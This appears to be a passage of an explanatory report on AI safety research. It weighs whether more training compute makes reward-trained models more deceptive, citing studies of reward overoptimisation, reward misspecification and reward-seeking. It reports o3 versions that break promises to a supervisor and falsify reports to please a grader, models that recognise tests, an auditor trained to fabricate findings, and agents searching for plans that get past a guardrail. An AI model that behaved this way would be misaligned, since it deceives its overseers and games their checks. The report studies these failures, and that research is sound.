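The original Scientist AI proposal gives two replies. One is that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer, and ten extra bits divide its prior by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This works well against an honest theory with an agenda added. With about a thousandth of the honest theory's weight, the altered version could lower the average estimate of harm by at most about 0.1 percentage points. But a theory describing Christiano's simulated universe might be shorter than the honest theory, because the universe's inhabitants could work out our physics for themselves. Nobody knows the real lengths, but if that theory took 900 bits and the honest one took 1,000, its prior would be 2¹⁰⁰ times as large.

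The second reply is that working out a takeover plan uses scarce computation, leaving less for accurate predictions, so the theory would fit the data less well. That disadvantage would shrink as compute grew.

The 2026 paper adds that a posterior can describe a malicious agent without being one. If the data pointed to such an agent, the posterior would give the agent's harmful acts a high probability, which would make the guardrail stricter. People could also discover the agent by asking the system to explain the data. The point about the guardrail holds for a theory that honestly describes an agent in our world, but not for Christiano's case, where the agent chooses the theory's answers and can answer "no harm".

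In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments for thinking that an advanced imitator of humans would cause extinction, including Christiano's and the one about deceptive alignment. Their conclusion concerns systems that imitate people, whereas the Scientist AI is meant to predict the world.

The cautious guardrail from 2024 uses the most pessimistic of the leading theories, which would offer more protection than an average. If the true theory were among them and predicted danger, a dishonest theory's prediction of safety couldn't outweigh it. But if the dishonest theory were favoured over the true one by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, the guardrail would include the true theory only if its cutoff α were about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, and a cutoff that low would make it block almost any new action.

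## Does more compute make reward-trained models worse?

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that systems trained for reward may become more deceptive as developers train them with more compute, and proposed the Scientist AI as an alternative. One concern is that optimising a flawed measure of success for too long can produce a worse model than stopping early. The other is that a model may learn to do whatever earns a high score, even when its developers want something else. Experiments support both concerns, though results vary widely between models and training methods.

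### How a proxy reward parts from the real aim

Developers rarely have a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then uses its score as the reward. The score only approximates what people want, and training can exploit its errors.

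In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, because human ratings would have been expensive. They treated the gold model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels and optimised a language model against each proxy. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

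They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised model from the original one. The gold score R then closely followed

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling,

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

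where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond d = 5, the chosen answers are worse than the original model's. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

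Ordinary noise in the reward model doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions with the same variance, an answer that scores four points above average is on average two points above average in true quality. Selecting from more answers still improves quality, but by less than the score rises. Rare, large errors can explain the fall. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful but exploits a flaw that gives it an enormous score. The highest-scoring of 10 answers has a 0.1% chance of being such an answer, while the highest-scoring of 100,000 almost certainly is one.

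Whether extra resources hurt depended on how Gao and colleagues used them:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More optimisation against the same proxy | Gold score rises, then falls |
| Larger reward model | Higher gold scores |
| Four times as many comparisons | Substantially higher gold scores |
| Four passes through the same comparisons instead of one | No change in gold scores |
| Larger language model (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) | Less improvement, but the peak comes at almost the same KL divergence |

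The last row counts against a simple link between size and harm. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both language models.

### Sudden changes of strategy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did find, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, that larger networks could do more harm. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, diabetes treatment and a video game, and varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of these rewards, more capable networks scored lower on the true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at some network size because the network switched strategies.

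In one simulation, a car had to merge onto a busy highway. The aim was to shorten commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. For example, if 20 cars all travel at 50 km/h after a merge, their average speed is 50 km/h. If one car stops and the other 19 travel at 60 km/h, the average rises to 57 km/h, but the stopped car never arrives. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning that larger ones would stop the car.

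The other four rewards did not cause such damage. One rewarded the pilot in the video game for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true aim was a high score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Greater capability strengthened whatever behavior the flawed reward encouraged, and in this case that behavior was mostly useful.

### What a limited number of comparisons can support

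*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with GPT-4 used to judge quality.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one for a simplified setting in which the true quality of answers has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the expected improvement is at most

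σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the user's prompt. The limit on the right arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer has no information about the rest.

If p is 1, then 500 comparisons limit the improvement to 3.7σ and 500,000 limit it to 5.3σ. A thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 41%. Allowing K to grow well beyond log(pM) does not raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

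Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best improvement grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), as predicted, although a formula using log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy model. As with a fixed collection of text, a developer can use compute to extract what the comparisons contain, but improving the model further requires more comparisons.

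### A unique optimum that is worse than the starting model

Reward training often includes the KL penalty described earlier, which keeps the model close to a reference model. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability for answer y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀),

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has exactly one best solution. To see why, define

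π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log [π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

When we substitute this into J, the terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the unique optimum. It is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

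The penalised reward objective is also well-posed in Tykhonov's sense, as log loss is. By Pinsker's inequality, a model whose score is within ε of the maximum gives every answer a probability within √(ε/2β) of its probability under the optimal model. Without the penalty, the optimum would not be unique if two answers tied for the highest reward.

Suppose that a chatbot can give two answers to a medical question. The reference model gives the correct, cautious answer 80% of the time and a confident but false one 20% of the time. The people who supplied the comparisons liked confidence, so the reward model scores the correct answer 1 and the false one 2. The optimum then depends on β:

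| Model | Correct answer | False answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 60% | 40% | 1.40 |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 35% | 65% | 1.65 |
| Optimum with β = 0.1 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 2.00 |

Each optimum is unique, and each is worse for patients than the reference model. With β = 0.5, a training run that stopped when the false answer had reached 30% would leave a better model than one that continued to the optimum. More compute would move the network closer to the optimum and make the false answer more likely. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty, much like stopping early, limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

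Bayes' rule is the special case of the same formula in which the answers are hypotheses, π₀ is the prior, β is 1 and the reward is the log-likelihood, log P(D | h). Then π\*(h) is the posterior, P(h) P(D | h)/P(D). The Scientist AI's target and the chatbot's target are both unique, but they differ in the factor that multiplies the starting probabilities. For the Scientist AI, this factor measures how well a hypothesis predicts the data, and for the chatbot, it measures how highly the reward model scores an answer.

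The economist Joshua Gans, in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), treats training on human feedback as this kind of reweighting and argues for keeping these factors apart because it can amplify the errors of a misaligned reward. He compares putting preferences into the training loss with training a predictor on a strictly proper scoring rule and applying preferences afterwards. Under the second approach, if missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the user should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. A user who weighs these errors differently can change the threshold without retraining the predictor. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, applying preferences afterwards is at least as good for every decision problem. The advantage can reverse if people find the probabilities hard to use, and the threshold still has to weigh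 the errors correctly.

### Models that side with their grader

The chatbot's reward was wrong about medicine. A model can also learn, more generally, to work out what the grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of Python code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If both copies shift towards the style their grader rewards, the model is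 following the grader rather than the users. The team first checked the method on models it had trained to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less between versions. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests, but weaker and mixed on the other two.

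Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete the work only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty | Documents describe the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
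| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise more than twice as often as the early one in the first case, but less than half as often in the second. Further training had made its honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, the late version's behavior again differed much more between the two cases than the early version's did.

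The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and it may not extend to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the invented documents don't work well on it.

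Training models to cheat on coding tests affected them to very different degrees. On short coding tasks, it raised the grader's influence on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

The variety of training tasks may help explain why some runs produce this behaviour. A trick that suits one kind of task earns extra reward only on that kind, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn it on every kind. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough diversity lets it dominate even if it was very rare at first. If this is right, extra compute may matter partly because it lets developers train on more kinds of task. In December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a framework for testing such arguments in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science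 of RL Dynamics* (2026). It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

### Do errors become more systematic with scale?

A model that deceives people in pursuit of a goal should make errors that point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether errors become more consistent as models improve. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

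error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. This share can rise while the model improves. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the total error drops by two thirds, but incoherence rises from 33% to 50%.

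Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, networks learned to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function. Increasing their size reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they could reliably optimize it over many steps.

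These results count against the idea that a more capable model's failures will always look like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They are weaker evidence about flawed rewards, because the main tests had clear correct answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that a badly specified training objective would come to account for most of the error as other sources of error shrank. The chatbot shows how this could happen, since at β = 0.1 it gives the false answer almost every time, which makes its error nearly all bias.

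### Does deception grow with compute?

The o3 experiment is the closest of these studies to a direct test of Bengio and colleagues' warning, because it compares versions from the same run. It supports the warning with a qualification, since more reinforcement learning made the model more likely to deceive when it had learned that the grader would reward deception. Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator. METR detected more cheating in that model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

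The o3 run had no safety training, so it doesn't show whether such training could outweigh the effect. The result also failed to replicate on Olmo 3, which suggests it may not hold generally.

Any such trend is harder to measure when models can tell they are being tested. In Højmark and colleagues' study, some models recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test, and one reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. A low rate of misconduct could therefore come from better aims, recognising the test, or both.

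Changing the reward can matter more than changing the amount of training. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own, and the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same target was more robust. They also had to include targets without hidden behaviours to keep false alarms rare. The trained auditor matched Claude Opus 4.6 on their combined measure.

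Training can also reward honesty directly. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved results on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model gpt-oss-20b but got much weaker ones on other models. They suspect their training data was not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

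### No training satisfies its objective exactly

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the problem affects every kind of training, including training on likelihood. They criticise what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that a trained model is the best solution to its objective. This belief is almost certainly false, because approximation, estimation and optimisation errors remain in practice. The objective is also an imperfect translation of what its developers want.

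Maier and colleagues connect these gaps to mathematical work on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In the cases studied, optimising the proxy continues to help if very large differences between the proxy and the true goal are rarer than very large values of the true goal, but makes things worse if those differences are common enough, as with the rare harmful answers that earned an enormous score. Developers can't measure these extremes for goals they can't define, so Maier and colleagues call for limiting optimisation by either stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

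The evidence supports caution more than it supports expecting disaster. The mathematical results cover particular families of probability distributions, and not knowing which case applies is no reason to treat the worst one as the default. Developers may also be able to estimate a safe limit. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had a gold score, but Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests a limit based on the number of comparisons, if its simplifying assumptions are accurate enough.

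The argument about imperfect training applies fully to likelihood and Bayesian objectives, although the Scientist AI's developers could reduce even the estimation error by simulating more training cases.

The argument about imperfect objectives applies here too, but the damage is limited. When 60% of the passages on a medical question gave a false answer, log loss was lowest for a model that gave that answer a probability of 60%. Further training brings the model closer to 60%, and going above that would increase the loss. The chatbot's reward, by contrast, raised the false answer's probability from 20% towards 100% as the penalty weakened. A bad prior can still put a posterior far from the truth, but that posterior is fixed, and more computation only brings the network closer to it.

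This protection weakens if another system searches for outputs that the predictor rates highly. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. An agent that proposes a single dangerous plan has a 0.01% chance of getting it through, but one that searches 100,000 of them will find about ten that pass. The guardrail's estimate has become a proxy reward, even though the guardrail was trained on a well-posed objective. Extra compute can make the guardrail more accurate, but it can also let the agent search more plans.
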